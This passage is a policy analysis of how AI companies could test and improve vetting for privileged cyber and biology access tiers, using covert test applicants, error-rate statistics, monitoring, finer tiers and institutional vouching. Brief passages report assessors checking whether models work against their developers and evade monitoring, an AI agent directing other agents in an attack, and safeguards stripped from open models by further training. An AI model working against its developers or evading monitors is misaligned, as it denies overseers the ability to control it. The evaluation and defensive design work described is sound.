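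Proposals for testing companies that make synthetic DNA have gone further. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, compares three ways to assess how these suppliers screen customers. An assessor can send a supplier prepared cases and grade its answers, inspect its records, or place undisclosed test orders through the usual channels. Prepared cases show whether a supplier can screen well, but not whether it does so in routine work. Inspecting records has the broadest scope but depends on how faithfully the supplier keeps them.

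In *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American nonprofit, describes a plan to place covert DNA orders in 2024 and 2025, using customers with different attributes, and to brief the industry in an anonymised report. EBRC's Mackelprang wrote in June 2025 that early results would be available soon, but a search found none.

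### Covert test applications

In a covert test application, an authorised tester applies without the reviewers knowing it is a test. The tester poses as someone the program should refuse, so any approval is a mistake. Unlike a study of real members, this test doesn't depend on detecting misuse later.

An outside team would first decide which kinds of attacker to imitate and what counts as a failure. It would then apply for access over several months, answer the reviewers' questions and record each decision. One senior person outside the review team would hold a list of the test accounts and keep the default safeguards on for any the reviewers approved.

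If reviewers admit six of 30 test applicants, the estimated rate of false admission is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. If they admit none, the upper bound is about 10%, by the *3 ÷ n* rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In a GAO test of about this size, all 31 insurance sales representatives it contacted directed a fictitious customer to a suitable health plan, but GAO warned that the finding did not generalise to other representatives.

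Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no admissions. Running that many is hardly possible if each test needs a convincing organisation behind it. NRC reports that GAO began setting up five shell companies with websites in 2020 for its investigation of radioactive materials, and GAO published the investigation in July 2022. In the worked example, 3,000 tests would equal almost a third of the applicant pool. Reviewing them at $500 of staff time each would cost $1.5 million, not including the cost of creating the applicants.

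Frequent tests could also change the behaviour they measure. Even 30 tests would outnumber the 10 real attackers in the example, so reviewers might become more suspicious. The company may welcome that, but its error rate could rise again when the tests stop.

Covert tests are better suited to finding large changes. If a new rule cut the false admission rate from 40% to 20%, about 80 tests before the change and 80 after it would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The applications in each set need to differ, because repeating one false story would mainly measure how well the vetting catches that story.

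Adding more test applicants doesn't show how well vetting stops kinds of attackers the testers never imitate. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes a test in which 18 of 20 fictitious applicants still had subsidised health insurance months later. The investigators tried to act as ordinary consumers would, and GAO called the results illustrative. The results can't show how many real applicants are fraudulent, or how often a more skilled fraudster would succeed.

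An overall rate for an AI tier would depend on the mix of attackers who apply, which nobody knows. The table uses invented figures.

| Kind of malicious applicant | Share the program admits | Share of attackers in pool A | Share of attackers in pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| Front organisations | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Genuine professionals | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| **False admission overall** | | **15%** | **48%** |

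The program treats each kind of applicant the same way in both pools, but its overall false admission rate is three times as high in pool B.

Testers would struggle to imitate a real professional who intends harm, because that person's file looks just like an honest colleague's. The best estimate of the share of such attackers who get approved is therefore the program's approval rate for honest professionals with similar evidence, unless something in an attacker's past would alert a careful reviewer.

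### Applications from people known to be legitimate

That share is much easier to measure. A company or an auditor can recruit security staff and scientists who have a real need for the tier and ask them to apply truthfully. The reviewers don't know which applicants are recruits, and every refusal of a recruit counts as a false exclusion.

If the program refuses 10 of 200 recruits, the estimated refusal rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9%. With 800 recruits and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 7%. Nobody has to create a false identity, so the cost is mostly the recruits' time. At five hours each and $100 an hour, 200 applications would cost $100,000.

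The organisers can't be certain that every recruit is honest, but the test doesn't require certainty. If one in 1,000 recruits were secretly malicious, a group of 200 would contain 0.2 of them on average, too few to affect the result.

A bigger danger is recruiting people who pass vetting unusually easily. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) used 41 customer profiles based on real researchers, each with a simulated order for a dangerous DNA sequence. Two human experts and five AI models checked facts such as whether the customer worked at the stated institution or appeared on a sanctions list. The experts were right 89.0% of the time and the best AI system 90.2%, but 41 profiles are far too few to establish such a small difference.

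Acelas and colleagues found the researchers for their study through publications, patents and news articles, so everyone had a public record. They acknowledge that this leaves out many students, laboratory technicians and industry staff, and that accuracy may be lower for them. They also scored only the gathering of facts, not the decision to fill or refuse an order. A test of an AI tier would need to recruit separately from groups that the tier's rules may disadvantage. If a program refused 32% of independent applicants, as in the earlier example, 50 recruits would be enough to expose the problem, because 16 refusals would give an interval of about 20% to 47% for the refusal rate.

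A test that uses only recruits who agree to finish an application can't measure how many people would have given up. An auditor could count them by inviting a random sample of eligible firms to apply and recording where each one stops. Some firms would ignore the invitation because they don't want the tier, so the auditor would also have to ask firms why they stopped or never applied.

This test and the covert one should be run together, because a program could pass the covert test by refusing everyone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes testing human checkers with planted errors, and scores false alarms as well as misses for the same reason. Using both results, a company can calculate d′, which measures how well its evidence separates the two groups:

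*d′ = z(share of test attackers refused) − z(share of legitimate recruits refused)*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If the program refuses 24 of 30 test attackers and 10 of 200 legitimate recruits, d′ is about 2.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.1. From this result, the company would know that its evidence separates the two groups fairly well, at least for the attackers the testers imitated, but it would still be quite uncertain about the best pass mark.

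### Paired applications

To test whether a program treats some groups unfairly, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's country or employer. If the program treats the two versions alike, then among pairs where it refuses only one application, it should refuse each version about equally often.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 pairs, refusing only the foreign version in 11 pairs and only the American version in one. In the other 88, both versions get the same decision, so those pairs don't reveal a difference. If country had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time.

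About 90 pairs of applications would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, but detecting a two-point gap could take nearly 800 pairs. Reviewers might notice two almost identical applications, so the auditor should send them at different times and to different reviewers.

Keeping the rest of each application identical can also hide an important disadvantage. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reports DNA suppliers' observation that scientists at respected universities in some sub-Saharan countries commonly use personal email accounts instead of university ones. Some highly reputable laboratories also have no formal process for approving research. If an auditor gives a fictitious African scientist the email address and paperwork of an American one, reviewers may treat both fairly while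 the program continues to refuse real African scientists who lack those credentials.

An auditor therefore needs two comparisons. The first uses files that are identical except for the applicant's country, to measure how reviewers respond to nationality itself. The second uses honest recruits who submit whatever evidence is normal in their own country, to measure the total disadvantage. Acelas and colleagues found that the AI systems' errors varied by region, but they used different people in each region and only six from the United States, so their results can't isolate the effect of country.

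The program may be right to treat the groups differently even if the gap is clear. Sanctions may require it, or one kind of affiliation may carry a higher risk. The company would then have to explain why the sanctions or the higher risk justify the additional refusals.

### Two reviews of the same file

A company can test its reviewers' consistency without inventing applicants. It takes a random sample of past applications, removes the decisions and gives the files to a second set of reviewers. Reviewing 200 files at $500 each would cost another $100,000.

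Simple agreement can make the reviewers look better than they are. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 10 of the 200 applicants and agree on 192. That is 96% agreement, but two people who each refused 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)*

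Here kappa is about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The reviewers agreed on only six refusals, and each refused four people whom the other would have admitted, so the outcome for those eight applicants depended on which reviewer handled the application.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. Acelas and colleagues compared a person's grades with an AI model's on 135 answers and reported 83% agreement, against 63% expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.63. Those percentages actually give a kappa of 0.54.

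Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. When one reviewer would admit an applicant and the other would refuse, one of them must be wrong about how that person would use the tier. Eight disagreements in 200 files therefore mean at least eight errors in 400 decisions, so the two reviewers' average error rate on those files is at least 2%. It could be much higher, because both reviewers can be wrong about the same applicant. Two careful reviewers would probably both have approved Peter Williams, who stole his employer's exploits.

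The US government has struggled to measure the quality of its vetting for security clearances. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed every phase of the process, and that its measure of investigation quality was unreliable. An AI company shouldn't assume that a quality score it devises itself will be more reliable.

### Random admission

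The most direct remedy for selective labels, where outcomes are known only for admitted applicants, is to randomly admit some applicants whom reviewers would otherwise refuse and observe what they do with access. This is safe only in a low-risk tier and only for borderline applicants.

Suppose that access to a tier is worth $10,000 to a legitimate user, and that a malicious user would do $1 million of added harm (*H*). The admission threshold is then about a 1% chance of being malicious. If the company admits 200 applicants at that threshold, it should expect about two to misuse the tier, causing $2 million of harm, while the other 198 gain $1.98 million. The experiment's expected net cost is only about $20,000 because harm and benefit nearly cancel at the threshold. This calculation depends on the reviewers' estimates, and a mistake about *H* could be disastrous in biology.

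The company would learn much more about benefit than about misuse. It could compare admitted users with similar applicants who were left out, looking at how many flaws each group fixed or how quickly it dealt with break-ins. Because the applicants left out could still use ordinary or downloaded models, the difference between the groups would measure *B*, the tier's added benefit. The company would need about 64 people in each group to detect a benefit half as large as the typical variation between users, and about 400 to detect one that was a fifth of that variation.

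If 1% of the borderline group were malicious, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no misuse among 200 people, even if monitoring caught all of it. If one in 1,000 were malicious, the chance would be 82%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a three-month trial of a cyber tier that detects no misuse.

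A company with a queue of applicants can measure the benefit of access without admitting anyone it would normally refuse. Reviews for Anthropic's Red Team Access can take weeks, and organisations that qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic could set the order of reviews by lottery, then compare organisations already approved for Red Team Access with similar ones still awaiting a decision. Every applicant would face the same checks. Urgent cases, such as a hospital under attack, should skip the lottery.

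### Overlap between detection methods

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company can estimate undetected misuse in a similar way. Suppose an automated monitor finds 20 malicious members, and a separate investigation of the same period finds 15, six of whom the monitor had also found. The monitor caught six of the 15, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all malicious members, there must be about 50:

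*total ≈ (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50*

The two methods found 29 different people, so about 21 remain undetected. The estimated total is very uncertain because so few people were found by both methods. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 35 to 80 for the total.

The estimate also assumes that being caught by one method doesn't make a member more or less likely to be caught by the other. Careless attackers break that assumption because both methods find them easily. In the earlier example of 100 malicious members, monitoring caught 90% of the 50 careless ones and 2% of the 50 careful ones. If a second method caught the same share of each group, each method would find about 46 people, and about 40 or 41 of them would be found by both. The formula would then give a total of 52 instead of 100, missing nearly all the careful attackers.

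The estimate can also be too high. If the company bans everyone its monitor catches before the investigation starts, the investigators may have little chance of finding the same people, and the overlap will be too small. Investigators should therefore work from stored records covering the whole period, without knowing whom the monitor flagged.

Choosing members at random for a full investigation would make the two samples more independent. Investigators could still fail to recognise misuse, and a random sample of a few hundred members might contain no attackers. No vetted member is publicly known to have misused an AI tier, so outsiders have no data for the formula. A company could first try the method on ordinary users, since it bans far more of them.

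### Keeping the tests legal and safe

A private tester who uses a forged passport may be committing a crime, even if the AI company agreed to the test. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, and lying to federal officials can also be illegal. The outside company that checks identities would have to consent too. Testers without government backing might therefore have to rely on real people applying with their own documents, which would reveal little about how well vetting catches forged IDs.

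A test can also set off a real investigation. Mackelprang notes that suppliers could report some test orders to the FBI, and calls for consistent assurances from the bureau to protect testers and avoid wasting agents' time. An AI company that reports suspicious applicants would need a similar arrangement to confirm quickly whether an applicant was a tester.

Some vetting tests are too risky to run. GAO planned to import radioactive material to see whether customs officers would check the licence, but abandoned that part of its investigation over safety and security concerns. Vetting for an AI tier is easier to test safely, because the company can approve a tester's account without relaxing the safeguards on it.

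People whose details appear in a test also need protection. Acelas and colleagues removed personal information before publishing their data so that nobody would associate real researchers with simulated threats. If the company refuses honest recruits, it should not count those refusals against their later applications.

Auditors should publish the error rates, the number of tests and the general kinds of applicant, but not the details that got test applicants approved. GAO left sensitive information about its methods, and one of its findings, out of the public version of its radioactive materials report. Inside the company, reviewers can know that tests happen, but they shouldn't know when. Managers should use the results to fix the process rather than punish the reviewer who handled the application.

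### Who should audit the programs?

AI companies can already run double reviews and recruit honest applicants, and they have little reason to wait. They are less suited to measuring how often they admit people they should have rejected, because they can choose easy tests or keep bad results private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) makes a similar argument about DNA suppliers. The advocacy group says that letting suppliers vouch for their own compliance left dangerous gaps, and it wants third parties to test how screening performs under pressure.

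The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would go further by requiring audits of DNA suppliers' customer checks and adversarial tests at random intervals. Suppliers that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing their approved status. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would test and evaluate ways of screening customers. The bill doesn't cover access to AI models, but its approach could work there too, since a company can't prepare specially for a test whose date it doesn't know.

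OpenAI now has outside assessors, but none of their reported work covers vetting applicants. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine issues such as whether models work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch them.

The terms of that access would also make vetting hard to audit. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the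 groups. An auditor would need to question reviewers privately and read the files of refused applicants, including reasons for refusal that the applicants never saw.

Auditors also need an agreed standard. Carter and colleagues conclude that customer-screening standards are not yet settled enough to certify DNA suppliers. They suggest starting with a few warning signs that every responsible supplier would follow up, such as a customer who tries to stay anonymous. AI companies have no shared minimum either. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes tiers for different kinds of security work. An auditor would therefore have to test each tier separately, and could not assume that a pass at Anthropic meant the same thing as a pass at OpenAI.

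A government body, or an independent group working with its authority, seems best placed to run the covert tests. It could protect testers legally, choose the applicants and dates without asking the company, and publish comparable rates. The office that helps decide who enters the tier should not run the tests, because it would be testing its own decisions.

### Which rates can be measured?

Companies could already measure how often they wrongly exclude legitimate users, overall and by group, as well as gaps between countries and disagreement between reviewers. A few dozen tests could also show whether simple impostors and basic front organisations usually get in. A randomised queue would give a first estimate of the benefit of access.

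The base rate is much harder. In principle, a company could work it out from the share of all applicants it approves and its two error rates:

*p = (1 − r − approval rate) ÷ (1 − r − q)*

In the worked example, the program approves 94.925% of applicants, refuses 5% of legitimate ones and admits 20% of malicious ones, so the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the company believed that it refused 4% of legitimate applicants, the formula would give 1.4%, and if it believed that it refused 6%, the result would be negative. The company would need about 730,000 honest recruits to measure this refusal rate to within 0.05 percentage points, and the base rate would still be very uncertain.

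For rare, skilled attackers, even the rate of false admission may never be measurable. If investigators somehow identified every such person who had ever applied to a tier, and found that there were five and the program had refused them all, the true rate of admission could still be as high as 45%. Additional covert tests wouldn't solve this, because testers would have to match what a state can do with years of preparation and a real business. By the time they had run enough tests, the attackers' methods and the company's rules would probably have changed.

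Covert tests can still show that a vetting program is too weak. If testers with public information and a small budget get in 40% of the time, a well-funded group imitating the same kind of applicant can probably do at least as well. If the testers never get in, the company learns very little about whether such a group could.

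## Can monitoring, finer tiers or institutional vouching reduce both errors?

If the evidence about applicants stays the same, a stricter admission standard keeps out more attackers but also more defenders and scientists. To reduce the harm from both kinds of error, a company has to get better evidence or make each mistake less harmful. Institutional vouching mainly provides better evidence, while monitoring and finer tiers mainly limit the harm a wrongly admitted user can do.

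### Monitoring as a second check

Suppose that monitoring stops a share *m* of the harm that malicious members would otherwise do. Each false admission then costs *H(1 − m)* instead of *H*, and the admission threshold becomes

*B ÷ (B + H(1 − m))*

The threshold rises with *m*, so the company can admit people it would otherwise refuse. The table applies this to the worked example, with 10 malicious applicants among 10,000, an *H* of $10 million and a *B* of $10,000. Each row uses the best pass mark for that level of monitoring.

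| Share of harm stopped | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Total cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | about 1,070 | $21 million |
| 50% | 1.7 | about 640 | $15 million |
| 90% | 3.8 | about 150 | $5 million |

Better monitoring leads the company to admit more malicious people, but the total harm they do falls from $11 million without monitoring to about $4 million when monitoring stops 90% of the harm they would otherwise do. Monitoring can therefore reduce the cost of both errors even when it increases the number of false admissions.

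The company needs to know the share of harm it stops, which may be much lower than the share of attackers it catches. In the earlier example of 100 malicious members, monitoring caught 45 of the 50 careless ones and one of the 50 careful ones. If each careless attacker would do $100,000 of damage and each careful one $10 million, the company would catch 46% of the attackers but stop only about 3% of the harm.

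A company that notices a cyberattack in progress can cut off the account and warn the victim, but it can't take back advice it has already given to someone planning a biological attack. If a malicious biology user would do $10 billion of harm, monitoring would have to prevent 99.9% of that harm to bring *H* down to $10 million.

### Why monitoring needs stored data

An attacker can split a project into many requests that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it is unlikely to detect such a pattern.

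Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days when it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers in regulated industries found this difficult because their own rules limit who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports. Penetration testers have a similar problem, since their requests may describe a client's unfixed security flaws. In mid-2026, Anthropic told members of its cyber program whose data was not normally retained to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on, so at least their other work was still not stored.

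In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a system that scans customers' records for signs of sophisticated attacks. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* explains that the customer keeps 30 days of records in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. If Anthropic's software finds signs of an attack, it sends the customer a detailed alert and also alerts Anthropic, which can't read the records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the type of activity but not its content.

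Sending detailed alerts to the customer should work well when an honest employer has a rogue employee or a stolen account. It is much weaker against a front organisation, because the people who receive the alerts may be the attackers. The AI company would then have to decide whether to cut off a customer whose records it can't examine. Under OpenAI's system, customers can choose to share the relevant records when they appeal, so an honest testing firm might have to reveal a client's secrets to regain access.

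Some customers are also temporarily outside this kind of monitoring. Anthropic lets eligible organisations use its Fable models for internal work without data retention until they can move to the new system.

### False alarms and what they cost

If monitoring stopped half the harm in the worked example, the company would have about 9,350 honest members and one or two malicious ones. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of the honest members and the company permanently cut off everyone flagged, about 187 honest members would lose a total of about $1.9 million of benefit, less than the $6.6 million that monitoring saved. But if the false alarm rate were above about 7%, the lost benefit would exceed the saving.

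Human reviewers can reduce this loss by restoring access quickly. In the vetting system for biology that Feldman and colleagues propose in *Know Your Scientist*, software would collect warning signs, but a person would have to decide before anyone loses access. Monitors also need good records of normal behaviour to avoid false alarms, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that they lack these records.

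Vetting can supply part of that comparison, because applicants have said what they plan to do. Under an Anthropic approval email that a customer posted online, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the relaxed safeguards apply only to the uses in the application, and Anthropic can narrow or revoke this access if the user does something else. In a biological example from Feldman and colleagues, designs that resemble viral proteins are expected from someone developing an influenza vaccine, but they should prompt questions if the user applied to study mitochondrial genomes, the DNA in a cell's energy-producing structures.

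Monitoring is already in use, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for its new system, so outsiders can't yet quantify *m*.

### Finer tiers

A single tier must apply the same checks to users who want routine help and those who want the most dangerous functions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels instead. The framework, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, covers specialised tools such as protein-design models rather than general chatbots.

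Carter and Butchello base the checks on how dangerous the tool is and how the user gets it. They allow looser checks for hosted access because a developer can monitor requests to a model on its own servers but can't monitor or recall a downloaded copy.

| Risk level | Example | Checks to download the model | Checks for hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | None | None |
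| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Email or phone; affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Also identity, by ID or a call; a link to the scientific community | Email or phone; affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Also a specific project, with documents or a colleague who can confirm it | Same as a level 3 download |

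A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. DNA suppliers check their riskiest orders more thoroughly than even level 4 requires, often asking for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

Finer tiers could reduce both errors. In the worked example, suppose 90% of the legitimate applicants need only low-risk functions, with which an attacker could do just $100,000 of added harm. The company opens these functions to everyone and vets only the applicants who want the dangerous ones, who are the remaining 999 legitimate applicants and all 10 malicious ones. If the evidence is as good as before, the company refuses about 375 legitimate applicants at the best pass mark, instead of 1,070, and the chance that at least one malicious applicant gets into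 the upper tier is about 14%. The total cost, including the harm attackers do with the low-risk functions, falls from $21 million to about $6 million.

The remaining refusals fall on fewer people. Malicious applicants are now about 1% of those seeking the upper tier, so the company has to be stricter and refuses 38% of legitimate applicants there instead of 11%. These applicants do the most sensitive work, such as studying dangerous viral strains, and may have the most to gain from access.

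The result also depends on separating dangerous functions from harmless ones. If an attacker could combine several low-risk functions to do serious damage, opening the lower tier to everyone would be a mistake. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that best practices for assigning risk levels don't exist yet.

Even a light check can exclude people. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an automated lending system that required two working contact channels, usually a phone number and an email address. About one in nine applicants had only one and couldn't continue, however creditworthy they were. A biology tool that accepts either a phone number or an email address avoids that problem.

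Carter and Butchello based their framework on case studies, interviews and a workshop, and did not measure how many malicious or legitimate applicants its checks would stop.

### Letting institutions vouch

A university may have worked with a scientist for years, while an AI company sees only an application. Feldman and colleagues want to use that knowledge, and their proposal has three parts, which they call tiers although every user goes through all of them:

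- **Institutional gatekeeping:** The researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity, role and purpose. The AI provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government lists of, for example, sanctioned people and terrorist groups.
- **Output screening:** Software compares the biological designs a user generates with known pathogens and harmful functions. A suspicious match can lead to a temporary hold and a human review.
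- **Behaviour monitoring:** The provider looks for patterns over time that don't fit the user's stated research, such as repeated suspicious designs.

An institution that vouches for people who misuse the tools can lose access for all its staff. Providers could also share lists of users and institutions they have removed for misuse, so that an attacker couldn't just move to another company. But a shared list would also spread one provider's mistakes to the others. An honest scientist removed by mistake would then lose access to other providers' models too, and would need a way to correct every copy of the error.

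Vouching reduces both errors only if the institution knows something useful about the applicant and acts on it. The head of a laboratory may know that a colleague has made threats, or that an applicant with few publications is careful and reliable. But the employer of Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin, the ransomware negotiators who became attackers, would presumably have vouched for both. If institutions approved every employee who asked, their endorsements would add almost nothing to a check of the staff list.

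Threatening to cut off the whole institution gives it a reason to vet people more closely, but may also make it too cautious. Suppose a university has 500 users, each gaining $10,000 from access, and would lose all $5 million if an outsider it sponsored misused the tool. If the university expects to gain $1,000 from working with that person, it is better off refusing when the chance of misuse is above about one in 5,000. In the worked example, refusing is better for society only when the chance is above about one in 1,000.

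Feldman and colleagues admit that front institutions and careful insiders could still get through. They also say that warning thresholds will need adjusting with experience, and they leave appeals and review deadlines to each provider. Their main precedents are banks' know-your-customer checks and monitoring, and American rules that make laboratories control access to dangerous pathogens. These precedents show that institutions can run such a system, but not how accurate it would be. In the shell-company experiment, many firms skipped the identity check that international standards required.

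### Access by subject

A vetted virologist doesn't need help breaking into computers, and may not need answers about every kind of pathogen. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul proposes unlocking one category of content at a time. A classifier would identify the category of each answer, and the system would check whether the user had the credential for it. In an illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

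If the classifier was confident that an answer belonged to a restricted category, the system would block it and tell the user which credential was missing. If the classifier was uncertain, the system could allow the answer but log it in more detail and review it for safety. This would avoid refusing every borderline request, and a wrongly admitted user would have access to only one category rather than the whole tier.

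Experts would have to divide dangerous projects into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often people use each piece for good or harm. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing some ingredients of banned chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. Some harmful projects may be harder to divide this way, because each piece may also be essential to ordinary research.

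If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users can't be worse off, since anyone who declines the check would have been refused anyway. Wybitul argues that this needn't reduce safety, because the company can make the check strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. That may not be strict enough for biology. If each malicious user would do $10 billion of harm, the harm from just two in a pool of 10,000 applicants would outweigh everything the legitimate applicants gained.

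The proposal is still only a design, and Wybitul suggests that companies could start with a partial rollout to measure how much it inconveniences users. Existing classifiers could sort the requests, though attackers may be able to fool a classifier that is less capable than the model it checks. A more ambitious version, which Wybitul calls entirely theoretical, would store each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, so that switching off that part would remove the knowledge.

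### Giving defenders a head start

*Asymmetry by Design* argues that companies focus too much on how attackers might use a cyber capability and too little on whether defenders could use it safely. State-backed attackers can adapt open models, steal advanced ones or build their own, so withholding a tool from everyone may leave defenders facing attacks they can't match. In terms of the threshold rule, the paper argues that companies underestimate *B* and give too little weight to harm that would happen anyway.

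One proposal is to promote low-risk capabilities widely, give vetted defenders controlled access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a very small group. AI companies would choose the defenders by how securely they can handle the tool and how much other people depend on them. If an essential service such as an electricity utility has few security staff, the AI company could instead give access to the firms that protect it.

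Owners of the most powerful models could use them to test other organisations' systems and report what they find, without giving those organisations access to the models. A hospital would get part of the benefit with no risk of wrongly granting access, although it would have to trust the model's owner with sensitive systems. If this service gave the hospital half the value of direct access, wrongly refusing it direct access would do half as much harm.

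Project Glasswing's members found and repaired real flaws, which offers some support for giving defenders a head start. It doesn't show whether they stayed ahead of attackers, or whether choosing different members would have done more good. *Asymmetry by Design* presents its schemes as illustrations and warns that favouring large organisations could weaken smaller ones.

### Who gets left out, and who decides?

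Institutional vouching could shut out independent scientists. Feldman and colleagues propose letting a university or company sponsor such a person, check the project and take responsibility for it. They also suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is evidence of how risky that person is. But a university may refuse simply because it has little to gain, as in the example above. If its refusal is treated as a warning sign, an honest applicant would not only lack a sponsor but also be judged riskier.

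Sponsorship doesn't have to be the only route to access. Anthropic already accepts independent researchers and bug bounty hunters as individuals for its lowest cyber tier. For biology, Carter and Butchello would also accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of someone's affiliation. They report that some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

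That fear is part of a broader objection to vetting. A private company that controls access to the best research tools could influence which questions scientists study, and its records would link scientists' names to what they asked. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and audits that protect users' privacy. These would reduce the risk of surveillance, but they wouldn't give a refused scientist a way to challenge the decision.

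Moving the decision to a public body doesn't automatically solve this. Bloomfield and colleagues describe committees at the US National Institutes of Health that decide who may use people's genetic data. These committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research the committee dislikes. For data on dangerous pathogens, Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. AI companies could adopt the deadlines and appeals now.

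### Do open models make vetting pointless?

Vetting withholds nothing from an attacker who can download an equally good model, but it still burdens honest users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that further training has already stripped safeguards from open models and recovered dangerous information about pandemic pathogens. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't control models people run themselves, and say developers must not release the biological tools it covers as open source.

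In cybersecurity, the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so vetting can protect a temporary lead. In biology, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest controlling the data needed to build dangerous models. Some experimental evidence supports this. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. But further training on viruses that infect humans made Evo 2 better at predicting such viruses, so leaving data out offers limited protection if anyone can download the data and add it later. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict new data of the most dangerous kinds, since no one can recall data that is already public.

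### Could content filters decide alone?

A company could drop vetting and let classifiers apply the same rules to everyone. Access would not require a passport or an employer, and classifiers are easier to test than vetting. Most people would barely notice them, since Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its classifiers sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

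But when a defender and an attacker send the same request, a filter has to answer both or refuse both. For a dual-use task, filters alone therefore leave the company with the two blanket policies in the worked example, answering everyone or refusing everyone. Each costs about $100 million, compared with about $21 million for vetting with the best pass mark. Filters alone would be better if the harm were small enough to justify answering everyone or large enough to justify refusing everyone, or if the evidence from vetting were almost worthless. Better filters can still reduce the number of people who need vetting by allowing harmless requests that crude filters block.

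### Should the gravest biology have a tier at all?

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets a ceiling on its highest access tier and argues that nobody should build or deploy a system above it, whoever the users are. In biology, this would mean having no relaxed tier for the work most likely to help someone start a pandemic. The threshold rule supports that position if *H* is in the billions and even one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, because no vetting with a known error rate comes close to the accuracy needed.

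The drawback is that some vaccine and outbreak research would lose help with its hardest questions. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a possible compromise for dangerous data, called a trusted research environment. Scientists send their code to a protected computer system, which runs it on the data, and they can take away only results that have passed a safety check. Health researchers already analyze patient records this way, including through England's OpenSAFELY system. An AI company could let a vaccine team run a powerful model inside such a system and release only the results the team needs.

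That would reduce *H* without requiring the company to be certain about every scientist's intentions. But a protected system for training or running large AI models would be expensive, and the health examples don't show that it would work at that scale. The people checking the results would also have to recognise dangerous ones, which Feldman and colleagues argue nobody can yet do reliably for new biological designs.
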